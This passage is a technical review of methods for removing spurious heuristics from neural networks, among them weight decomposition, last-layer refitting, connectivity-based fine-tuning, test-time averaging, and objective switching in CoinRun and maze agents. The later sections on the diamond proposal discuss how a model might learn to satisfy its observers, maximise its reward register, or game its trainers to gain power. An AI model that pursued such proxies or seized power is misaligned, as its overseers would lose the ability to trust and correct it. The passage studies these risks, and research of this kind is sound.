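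Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of computation, and someone who wants to remove one heuristic doesn't need all the components. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts of the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs, and leave everything else in a remainder. During training they also run the model on ordinary text, with the remainder switched on, so that the components learn not to interfere with it. For CSS, the language that styles web pages, this took about 7% of the computation used for the full decomposition of the same model.

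Vigouroux and Sharkey's most precise edit concerned two Python conventions, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, they found components specific to each abbreviation. Deleting the components for either abbreviation suppressed that completion and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the writing directions in two pairs of components, after which the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The decomposition had to include ordinary text as well as the two phrases. When they decomposed the model on the phrases alone, deleting the resulting components badly damaged other predictions.

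The CSS experiment shows how overlap between abilities limits this approach. The method found 1,638 components that the model used on CSS, but the researchers could not delete them all because the model also used many of them on other kinds of text. They had to look for components that were rarely active elsewhere, such as one that responded to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Deleting individual components of this kind made predictions on CSS worse and had little effect on other languages. A shallow heuristic that shares most of its components with useful abilities would be hard to remove for the same reason. Removal can also fail if the decomposition misses a second mechanism that does the same job.

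Both of these studies used models that are tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) extended the approach to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3-8B by decomposing one weight matrix at a time. Its method, ASPD, learns activity features and weight components together, and switches each component on only when its matching feature is active. It also trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is easier in a deep network than working backwards from the final output.

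To test how well edits isolate their targets, they chose features at random from a separately trained autoencoder and deleted the weight components that most affected them. They divided the change in the target features by the change in all the others, then divided this ratio by the ratio they got from deleting the same number of components at random. A value of 1 means the edit was no better targeted than a random one.

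| Model | ASPD, one target | ASPD, several targets | VPD, one target | VPD, several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.1 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6.7 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

ASPD's edits were clearly better targeted than random ones, but VPD's were not. Although the test suits ASPD, which ties its components to activity features from the start, the results suggest that VPD doesn't transfer easily to larger models. VPD had supported a targeted edit in the small model its developers built it for.

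Beating a random edit is also a low standard. For a single target in Qwen-3-8B, the ratio of change in the target to change in other features was 0.053 before the comparison with random edits, so by that measure the other features changed about 19 times as much as the target. Some of those changes may be harmless, since features downstream of a target should change with it, but a result 11 times better than random is still far from a clean removal. Cao and colleagues also measured changes in features, not behaviour, so their comparison doesn't show that ASPD can remove a heuristic and improve a model's answers.

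### Choosing what to cut

If someone knows the cue and can delete it from the input, as with gendered words, deleting it is the first thing to try. This requires no interpretation of the network and provides a good baseline for more complicated methods.

When the cue is unknown, features are the best starting point because people can interpret them. SHIFT relied more on this interpretability than on the precision of the cut. The main requirement is a good sparse autoencoder for the model, which takes a lot of compute to train if nobody has published one. The autoencoder also has to keep running after the edit, because the amount to subtract depends on how strongly the features activate on each new input.

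Deleting a feature that carries a misleading cue can also remove knowledge the model needs. For example, a model that describes photographs should know that there is water in the background without concluding that the bird is a waterbird. Ablating the water feature removes both the knowledge and the inference, which did no harm in a classifier with a single job but could in a general model. Deleting a weight component that connects water to the bird's label would remove only the inference. In the terms of Ruthenis's argument, it would remove a rule and leave the world model intact. The numpy edit is close to this, since it broke a link between two pieces of text without generally preventing the model from writing "np". Weight components are therefore the most promising target in principle for heuristics in models with many uses, but nobody in these studies used them to correct a misleading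 heuristic.

Pruning neurons is mainly useful for improving accuracy on a narrow task when you have a handful of labelled examples and don't mind how the model's behaviour changes on other tasks. It is a poor way to change a model's goals, because nobody can tell from the deleted neurons which rule was removed, or whether other neurons can still implement it.

Cutting is most useful when examples that separate the heuristic from the intended rule are scarce or don't exist. In the emoticon experiment, training on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both measures, but training on ten did not.

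## Retraining on data where the heuristic fails

When there are examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer, engineers can retrain the model on them instead of choosing components to cut. They still have to decide how much of the network to retrain. Retraining only the last layer often works if the network has already learned the intended feature. If it hasn't, or if the cue and the feature are mixed together inside the network, engineers have to retrain earlier layers too. If no labelled examples separate the cue from the goal, they need another source of information to distinguish the two.

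### Refitting the last layer

The earlier layers of a classifier turn an input x into a list of numbers h(x), and the last layer usually computes a linear score w · h(x) + b. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way on biased data, then discarded w and b. They kept the earlier layers fixed and fitted new values of w and b on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples for every combination of label and cue.

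Suppose h(x) holds two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. With w = (1, 3), a waterbird on land scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the classifier labels it a landbird. In a balanced set, the background is uncorrelated with the label, so refitting w moves the background's weight towards 0. With w = (2, 0), the same image scores +2. The network still represents the background, but the classification no longer depends on it.

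This works only if h(x) already contains information about the bird. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds scored 94% on grey, though its worst-group accuracy with real backgrounds was only 38.4%. The score for a whole image was also roughly the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that, in this network, the heuristic competes with the better rule and does not support it.

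The table shows accuracy (%) on four standard tests before and after refitting. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic comments, and the cue is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
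| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages use the training mix of groups, in which the cue usually helps, so we should expect some loss. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, scored from 1.5 points lower to 3 points higher than refitting on worst-group accuracy. But it needs someone to record the cue in every training example, while refitting needs those records only for the small balanced set.

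On Waterbirds that set had about 500 images, fewer than the 2,048 numbers in h(x). A fit with so few examples can easily pick up chance patterns, so Kirichenko and colleagues penalised large weights, which pushes many of them to zero, and averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%. Retraining more of the network on the same images gave worse results than their method, with worst-group accuracy of 90.7% when they retrained the last block of layers and 35.6% when they retrained every layer from scratch.

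### Why balance matters

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that refitting gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Some earlier experiments had suggested that refitting helps even when the new data are as skewed as the old, which would remove the need for balanced data. To test this, the researchers varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the refit, and kept the total amount of data constant. Refitting also gave results close to those from training the whole network at the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Most of the benefit comes from the data, and refitting the last layer takes less compute than training the whole network. Exact balance isn't always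 best, since worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

Methods that seem to work without group labels balance the data indirectly. AFR, for example, weights each new example in proportion to exp(−γp), apart from a correction for class size, where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label and γ sets how strongly the method favours the network's mistakes. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95. Networks tend to fail where the cue misleads, so those examples gain weight even if nobody has identified the cue, but the data must include some of them.

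### Features that are missing or mixed

Refitting can only reweight what the network has already learned. On the small Waterbirds dataset, refitting a network without ImageNet pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. On the much larger CelebA dataset, refitting reached 85.0%, also without pretraining. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, a network initially learns the cue faster than the intended feature exactly when β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the cue and the feature and α is how often the cue agrees with the label. At α = 0.95, the cue needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the feature.

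Kirichenko and colleagues also tried images in which a handwritten digit on top was the cue and a second picture underneath determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. Refitting on balanced images still gave high accuracy if the lower picture was another digit or a garment, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, refitting worked well for all three kinds of lower picture.

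A control experiment makes the results at 100% less impressive. The researchers refitted a network trained on the top digits alone. It reached 92.1% on garments and 61.4% on vehicles, about as good as the networks trained on both halves. Seeing the lower picture in training clearly helped only when that picture was a digit (99% against 92%). So a successful refit doesn't prove that the biased network had learned the intended feature, since general-purpose shape detectors may be enough for an easy task.

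A different problem arises when the network has learned the feature but stores it together with the cue. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this on similar two-part images. They swapped in the upper or lower half of another image, recorded how much the output changed, and calculated

core share = E_core / (E_core + E_cue)

where E_core is the change from swapping the intended half and E_cue the change from swapping the cue. The average share was 69.9% for an ordinary network, 81.6% after refitting and 95.6% for a network trained with an uninformative cue.

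Chew and Wang traced most of the shortfall to a standard part of image networks. Just before the last layer, these networks average each channel of activity over all positions in the image. A channel may respond to both the digit at the top and the car at the bottom, and averaging combines the two responses into one number. The last layer can reduce that number's weight, but it can't separate the two responses. They replaced the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the image, and trained those weights along with the last layer on balanced data. The core share rose to 95.2%. Retraining the last convolutional layer as well as the classifier, which adjusts many more weights, reached only 85.7%.

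The gain in accuracy was smaller, from 75.6% with ordinary refitting to 79.0% on images where the cue misleads. On coloured digits, where the cue and the shape occupy the same pixels, the new method did no better than refitting. Texture and shape also share pixels, and refitting changes the balance between them only modestly. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted an ImageNet network on images with their natural textures removed. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of its decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while a network trained entirely on images without natural textures reached 81.4%.

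### Whether fine-tuning changes the mechanism

If the last layer isn't enough, the obvious next step is fine-tuning, which continues to train all the weights on new data. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether this changes how a network reaches its answers or only how well it scores on the new data. They used an idea called mode connectivity. Take two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ that both have a low loss, and move in a straight line from one to the other:

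θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss at each point on the straight line between their weights is no higher than the linear interpolation of their two losses at that point. A rise above that level is called a barrier.

Lubana and colleagues count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. A network that ignores backgrounds and one that depends on them are therefore dissimilar, even if they score equally well. The researchers conjecture that two networks use different mechanisms if there is a barrier between them that reordering the neurons doesn't remove. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments on larger image networks agreed. They also cite contemporary work by Juneja and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in language models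 tested on HANS-style sentences. The conjecture doesn't say that networks with no barrier between them always share a mechanism, so the absence of a barrier suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't prove it.

In their main experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images in which the position of a small box revealed the label, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With a small or medium step size, the network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and went back to following the box when it reappeared. A large step size produced a loss barrier between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. They warn that large steps are also likely to distort useful features, which would defeat the purpose of starting from a trained network. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also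 links large steps to less reliance on spurious cues.

Their alternative, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately looks for a network on the far side of a barrier. It minimises

L(clean; θ) + E_t|1 − L(biased; θ(t))| + (1/K) Σₖ ‖h̄ₖ(biased) − h̄ₖ(clean)‖²

The first term trains the model to answer correctly on images without the cue. The second term creates the barrier by pushing the loss towards 1 at θ(t), a random point on the line between the original weights and the new ones. A barrier alone could lead to any mechanism that differs from the original, so the third term selects the right one by moving the average internal activity on images with the cue towards the average on images without it, for each of the K classes.

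The table gives accuracy (%) for networks trained with boxes in 80% of the images and then corrected with 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, the box indicates the label but the rest of the image is random, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small steps | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
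| Fine-tuning, medium steps | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Refitting the last layer | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

Testing only on images without boxes would show almost no difference between ordinary and connectivity-based fine-tuning. The new method was less thorough on a harder version with 100 classes and boxes in 90% of the images, where the fine-tuned model still scored 46.0% on random images. All of these cues were artificial.

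Refitting looks much worse here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, but the two groups used different data for the correction. Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced set, in which the cue often appears with a label it doesn't predict, so a network that follows the cue makes mistakes and training corrects them. The images used here contained no boxes, so following boxes caused no errors for training to correct. Data collected for a repair should therefore include examples that contradict the cue, since examples that merely lack it may leave the heuristic intact.

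### Overlap between cue and concept

Before attempting a repair, it would help to know whether it is worth the effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) proposes measuring how closely the cue and the concept overlap inside the model. One probe predicts the task label from the model's internal activity, and another predicts the cue. The overlap is |cos(w_c, w_s)|, where w_c and w_s are the directions the two probes use. It is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Singh then added a penalty on this overlap while fine-tuning two models of about 1 billion parameters on data in which 99% of the examples carried or matched the cue.

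With the penalty, accuracy on data where the cue no longer helped rose by 10 points, both when the cue was capital letters in a sentiment task and when it was word overlap in MNLI. The penalty made no difference when the cue was a prefix such as "Speaker 1:". Probes could easily detect the prefix, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for sentiment, so the two directions had little overlap to remove.

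The evidence for this is weak. All four gains, for two models and two cues, are exactly 10.0 points, and the paper's plots label the variation between runs as "illustrative". In one model, the plots also show similar overlap between cue and concept for the word-overlap cue, where the penalty helped, and the prefix cue, where it didn't. Still, the idea fits Chew and Wang's stronger results. When cue and concept are mixed, refitting the last layer isn't enough, and a method that changes the features can help more. A cue can still do harm when the overlap is low. Accuracy was still 11.5 to 14 points lower on examples without the prefix, and refitting on balanced data, which Singh didn't try, might work better there.

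### When no labelled data separate the cue from the goal

Some methods try to make do with the original training data. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, find the words that most influence a classifier's answer and train a second model to predict the label from those words alone. The more confident the second model is, the more likely the method is to mask the words. Further training then adds a penalty for any difference between the classifier's predictions on the original and masked text:

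L = L_task + λ · JSD(p_masked, p_original)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.6%, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84.5%. On a cue-reversed test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 41.8%. An older method that gives less weight to easy examples reached 57.4% on that test, but its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.2%. An inherent weakness of masking is that it can hide words the model has good reason to rely on, such as "excellent" in a film review.

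A user may instead have examples that the network gets right for reasons the user approves of. Linhardt and colleagues' explanation-guided pruning weakens the parts of the network that those examples do not use. The user never has to name the cue, so the method could remove a heuristic that nobody has noticed. It could also weaken a useful skill that the examples do not need, much as the edit to remove memorised text damaged arithmetic. If the approved examples activate the heuristic, the heuristic will remain.

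For an agent, the missing information is usually the reward. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to get a *CoinRun* agent to pursue the coin without rewarding it in any level where the coin wasn't at the right-hand end. They first trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at that end. When they tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, it collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

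This result is weak evidence of even partial success, because each level is a corridor and anything that travels along it will touch many coins by accident. A script that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, got the coin 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's 3.63-point lead over the script could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall and ignored a coin just behind it.

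The repair used the ACE algorithm. The agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions. Both fitted the training levels, but one gave high reward at the right-hand end and the other at the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. When no person chose, it trained on the average of the two functions and reached 65.42%. The repaired agent also turned back for a coin in the situation where the standard agent had stayed at the wall.

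The result shows that very little extra information can correct a proxy, since the person made only one choice between two pictures. But the method also had access to levels where the proxy and the goal differed, though not to the rewards for those levels. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it found the two functions. DivDis, a similar published method, gives one network several outputs and penalises related predictions between them on unlabelled data. Armstrong and colleagues didn't report a comparison with an agent trained on real rewards in the new levels, so it isn't clear whether the remaining misses come from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. They also tested only behaviour, so the old tendency to run right may still be present in the weights.

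### Averaging over edited inputs

It is also possible to correct the answers and leave the weights alone. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each input so that the cue takes every possible value, run the model on all the versions and average the results:

f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) M(τ(x, s))

Here τ(x, s) is the input with the cue set to s, M is the model's probability for one of two labels, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. For a biography, the two versions would describe the same career, one with male names and pronouns and the other with female ones. The average includes both versions whichever one was the original input, so the original gender can't affect the answer if the editing is accurate.

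Under their assumptions, a cue shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount, λ(s) = log[P(s | label 1) / P(s | label 0)], calculated from the training data. Suppose 95% of the people with label 1 were women and 95% of those with label 0 were men, so the shift is +2.94 for women and −2.94 for men. If the career alone implies a probability of 0.70, the model gives 0.98 for a woman and 0.11 for a man. Averaging these equally gives 0.54 for both, which keeps people in the right order but distorts the probabilities. Weighting them by how likely each gender was in training given that career, 0.68 for women and 0.32 for men, gives 0.70 again. Matton and colleagues estimate such weights from the probability the model assigns to each edited text, and use equal weights when checks suggest the estimates are unreliable.

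They fine-tuned six language models with a cue of this strength and reversed the cue in the test. In one task, the models judged whether a person was an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the cue. In the other, the models graded solutions to maths problems, with the user's stated opinion of the solution as the cue. The table shows AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

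| Task | Fine-tuned to predict | No correction | Averaging | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Whole text and label | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation | Label only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Maths grading | Whole text and label | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Maths grading | Label only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 |

Averaging nearly matched balanced training on occupation. Removing the references to gender did too, scoring 0.919 and 0.942, which agrees with the success of word deletion on SHIFT's benchmark. On maths grading, averaging did worse than balanced training when the models learned only the label, but better when they also learned to predict the text. Gradient starvation would predict the worse result, because the models may not have learned to check the working and averaging can't add a skill they lack, but it doesn't explain the better one. Without any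 fine-tuning, the models already sided with the user so often that they scored 0.113 on maths grading, and averaging raised this to 0.609.

Averaging suits people who can't retrain a model or have no labelled examples that contradict the cue. They must know the cue and all its values, have a reliable way to edit it, and run the model again for each additional value. The method is harder to apply to an agent because its actions change what it sees next. It also leaves the heuristic in the weights, so the model follows the cue again whenever someone runs it without the edits.

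## Retraining on a different objective so that old heuristics fall away

The repairs described so far keep the model's task, but Ruthenis discusses changing it. Engineers would take a model trained on one objective, A, and retrain it on another, B, chosen to depend on something the world model already represents, such as diamonds. The rules learned for A would no longer be rewarded, so they would no longer deprive better rules of training signal. Because the model would already have the concept of a diamond, the quickest way to improve on B should be to attach new rules directly to that concept.

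Switching objectives is meant to reverse the usual order of training, in which heuristics form before the network has learned the concept its designers care about. The closest experiment, on small maze-solving agents, suggests that a second objective mostly adds new preferences to the old ones.

### The diamond proposal

Ruthenis took the idea from Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), which describes how simple techniques might produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Turner chose diamonds because they are easier to specify than human values. In the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of data and to imitate people's actions, which gives it a concept of diamonds before any reward training. In the second stage, engineers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs, or white shiny objects that aren't diamonds.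 The presence of a diamond then separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones better than any other simple concept the model has, so training should produce a rule based on it. Engineers could also check which internal features a diamond activates, and adjust the scenes until only the diamond feature fits the rewards.

Turner wants the model's first rule about diamonds to last, and expects competing rules that form later to get little reinforcement because the first already earns the reward. Ruthenis, by contrast, wants the rules from the first stage of training to fade. Both could get what they want if the first stage left few rules for acting. That is plausible for a model that has only learned to predict, though imitating people would leave some. It is much less plausible for an agent that has already trained on rewards.

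### An imperfect reward teaches its imperfections

Ruthenis reports that John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that the plan works only if the training for B is perfect. Otherwise, the updates reinforce whatever explains the imperfection. Suppose people judge 1,000 objects and mistake 20 glass imitations for diamonds. A model that approaches only real diamonds misses 20 rewards, while one that approaches anything people would take for a diamond gets them all. Random mistakes would do less harm because no simple rule predicts them.

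Turner expects mistakes to weaken the desired preference gradually, and does not need diamonds to be the model's only preference. The disagreement is about how rules compete during training. A few systematic mistakes could be enough to lose the intended rule if the rule that best fits the rewards replaces all the others, but if several rules persist, the model might end up with preferences for both diamonds and convincing imitations.

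*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022) raised a similar worry, that the model would acquire goals about glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. Turner replied that the model might have these goals in addition to the intended one, but agreed that the intended preference might not form properly and called this a main way the plan could fail.

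Obedience is harder to check than an objective involving diamonds, because a laboratory can test the stones. Charlie Steiner noted in reply to Ruthenis's essay that designers can only collect cases where some observer thinks the AI obeyed, so a model that learns the data very well learns to satisfy the observer.

Even a correct reward would not guarantee that the model adopts the intended goal. Erik Jenner, commenting on another proposal in the same essay, pointed out that many goals expressible in a model's existing concepts would earn high reward. A rich world model therefore makes wrong goals available along with the intended one. If the model already understands its own training, "maximise the number in my reward register" may be as simple for it to adopt as the intended goal.

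### Rules that are useful for any goal

Ruthenis's own objection is that many of the old rules would still be useful. Gaining resources and influence helps with almost any goal, so a habit of seeking power learned for A would be just as useful for B. Switching earlier would not solve this, because the beginnings of power-seeking would carry over and training on B would continue to develop them.

The switch could make matters worse. A model that wants power can work out what its trainers reward and do it as a means of getting power. Improving that ability might then raise the score on B faster than building a new preference for diamonds, in which case the preference would never form. Ruthenis offers no experimental evidence for this. The argument also depends on the model being capable enough to reason about its training, so it applies less to a switch made early.

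### Maze agents with two goals

Brown and Young studied a change of objective in a setting simple enough to vary systematically. They placed each agent in random 8 × 8 mazes, which it saw as images. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 points for every other step. There were 12 possible goals, made from three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring).

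They trained one agent from scratch on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 retrained agents. In 48 of them the first and second goals had nothing in common, in 40 the goals shared a colour or a shape, and in eight the goal stayed the same.

For the test, Brown and Young used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal. They put each of the 276 possible pairs in 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Training on a single goal doesn't reward any particular choice between two unfamiliar objects, so the agent's choices could have been erratic.

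They were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score A − score B)))

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure also covers another 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in some of their mazes. As with the CoinRun agent, reflexes could produce the same behaviour without planning.

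Even agents trained on one goal with a correct reward did not value the object's colour and shape equally. The agent trained on a red cross had a much stronger preference for crosses than for red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond shape preferred red. In a maze with one object, seeking its colour earns the same reward as seeking its shape, so which one the agent learns to prefer depends on the network's own tendencies. Agents usually preferred shapes. The cross was the most strongly preferred feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. A perfect reward for B may therefore still produce a preference for only one aspect of B, unless training includes contrasts like Turner's sapphires.

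The old preferences also survived the change of goal, whether or not the two goals shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly valued blue objects and diamond shapes, in addition to crosses. Agents trained on a greater variety of features pursued more kinds of object.

When the goals did share a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and its preference for the new one formed only weakly. The training curves suggest that the agent got little training signal for the new feature. Reward often fell when the goal changed but quickly recovered, and for some pairs of goals it did not fall at all, because the agent already went to the new object for the feature it knew.

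### Why the old preference stays

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the test. In a simplified version, each number is the weight of one feature, and an object's score v is the sum of its features' weights. The agent reaches a goal object that is alone in the maze with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training raises p by gradient ascent, with a learning signal of p(1 − p) that goes only to the features of the object in the maze.

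Suppose all the weights start at 0 and training on a red cross raises the weights for red and cross to 2 each, so the red cross scores 4. Engineers then switch to training on black crosses. A black cross starts with a score of 2 from the weight for cross, so p is 0.88 and the signal is about 0.105. For an untrained agent, p would be 0.5 and the signal 0.25. The weight for black therefore grows more slowly than it would from scratch. Nothing red appears in the mazes, so the weight for red gets no signal and stays at 2. If training continues until the black cross also scores 4, the weights for black and cross rise by 1 each.

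| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Score of a red ring | Score of a black ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the agent trained in two stages chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it picks the red one about 73% of the time, even though all its recent rewards came from black objects. More training on black crosses would not change the weight for red, because the signal for red is exactly zero throughout that stage.

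The full model adds a matrix S, which lets the agent learn some features faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It also has a term, with strength τ, that allows for agents not always reaching their goal. If φ lists the features of the goal and w holds the ten numbers, the score is v = φ · Sw and the gradient is

(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

It reaches zero when v = 1/τ. Training to that point changes the weights from w₀ to

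w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

With equal learning speeds and 1/τ = 4, this gives the example's increase of (4 − 2)/2 = 1 for both black and cross. Geometrically, this is the smallest change to w that gives the new goal a high enough score. It leaves the old preferences in place unless they conflict with the new goal.

The fitted model has 57 adjustable values, shared by all 298 agents. To test it, Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the preferences of those with two. The table shows the average error, measured as the divergence between predicted and observed choices.

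| Prediction | Error on two-stage agents |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.202 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.378 |

The large gap between the first and third rows is evidence against a clean switch, since an agent's latest objective predicted its preferences much less well than its whole history did. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values. That suits objects made from a colour and a shape, but goals such as honesty may not split into parts whose values add up.

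### Making the objectives conflict

The same model suggests a better way to make the switch. Suppose the second goal is a black ring, which shares no features with a red cross. After training in mazes that contain only black rings, the simplified agent has a weight of 2 on all four features, so it scores its old and new goals equally, at 4.

If every maze also contains an unrewarded red cross, the agent can go to the ring, go to the cross or do nothing, and at first it nearly always goes to the cross. If p_g is the probability of reaching the ring and p_d the probability of reaching the cross, the signal is p_g(1 − p_g) for each feature of the ring and −p_g p_d for each feature of the cross. With starting scores of 0 for the ring and 4 for the cross, these are 0.0174 and −0.0170. Both are small because the agent rarely reaches the ring, but training now lowers the old preference almost as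 fast as it raises the new one. This is a prediction from Brown and Young's equations, not a result they measured, because their analysis of persistence covers only mazes with one object.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a different kind of learner. Its artificial learners first picked up rules of conduct from people, then trained in a sandbox that rewarded only completing the task. Networks without full replay (training on all the old experience alongside the new) broke the rules more than 99% of the time within five exposures to each situation, at every learning rate in the study. A network with full replay broke them only about 12% of the time after roughly 21 exposures.

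In the sandbox, the learners kept meeting situations where the old rules applied but following them no longer earned reward. Brown and Young's second-stage mazes usually contained no trace of the first goal. This difference probably explains why the old behaviour vanished in the sandbox and lasted in the mazes. It also agrees with the retraining experiments on images, where data that only lacked the cue left the heuristic in place. An engineer who wants to remove the rules learned for A should therefore include situations in B where following them reduces reward, and should be wary of mixing in old data to preserve the model's abilities, since that data may preserve the rules as well. Power-seeking is hard to remove this way, because it is difficult to design a broad objective for which it is never useful.

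### Resetting layers

Engineers could also erase old rules directly by resetting some of the weights to random values. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) developed this method for agents that learn too much from their first experiences. To show an extreme case of the problem, the researchers let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, then updated it 100,000 times on them. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of ordinary training.

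In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues updated an agent nine times per step, which made it perform badly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. So the first agent had collected enough information to do well but could no longer learn from it.

To fix this, they reset part of the network at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer, which stores past experience. They tried this with three algorithms, and the table shows the average of the middle half of the scores.

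| Algorithm and tasks | Part reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari games | Last of 5 layers | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | Whole network | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 layers | 569 | 762 |

Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered. Emptying the buffer as well harmed performance seriously. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the buffer acts as a model of the world, so a reset agent loses its old behavior but keeps its knowledge. This is close to what Ruthenis hoped a change of objective would achieve, but here the knowledge survives because it is stored outside the network.

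Engineers who combined resets with a switch from A to B would have to recalculate the rewards in the buffer according to B, or the agent would relearn A from the old experience. Resets alone would not correct a proxy. If someone reset the *CoinRun* agent and retrained it on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end, it would probably learn to run right again. Nikishin and colleagues kept the same objective throughout and measured only scores, so their experiments don't show whether resets change what an agent pursues in unfamiliar situations.

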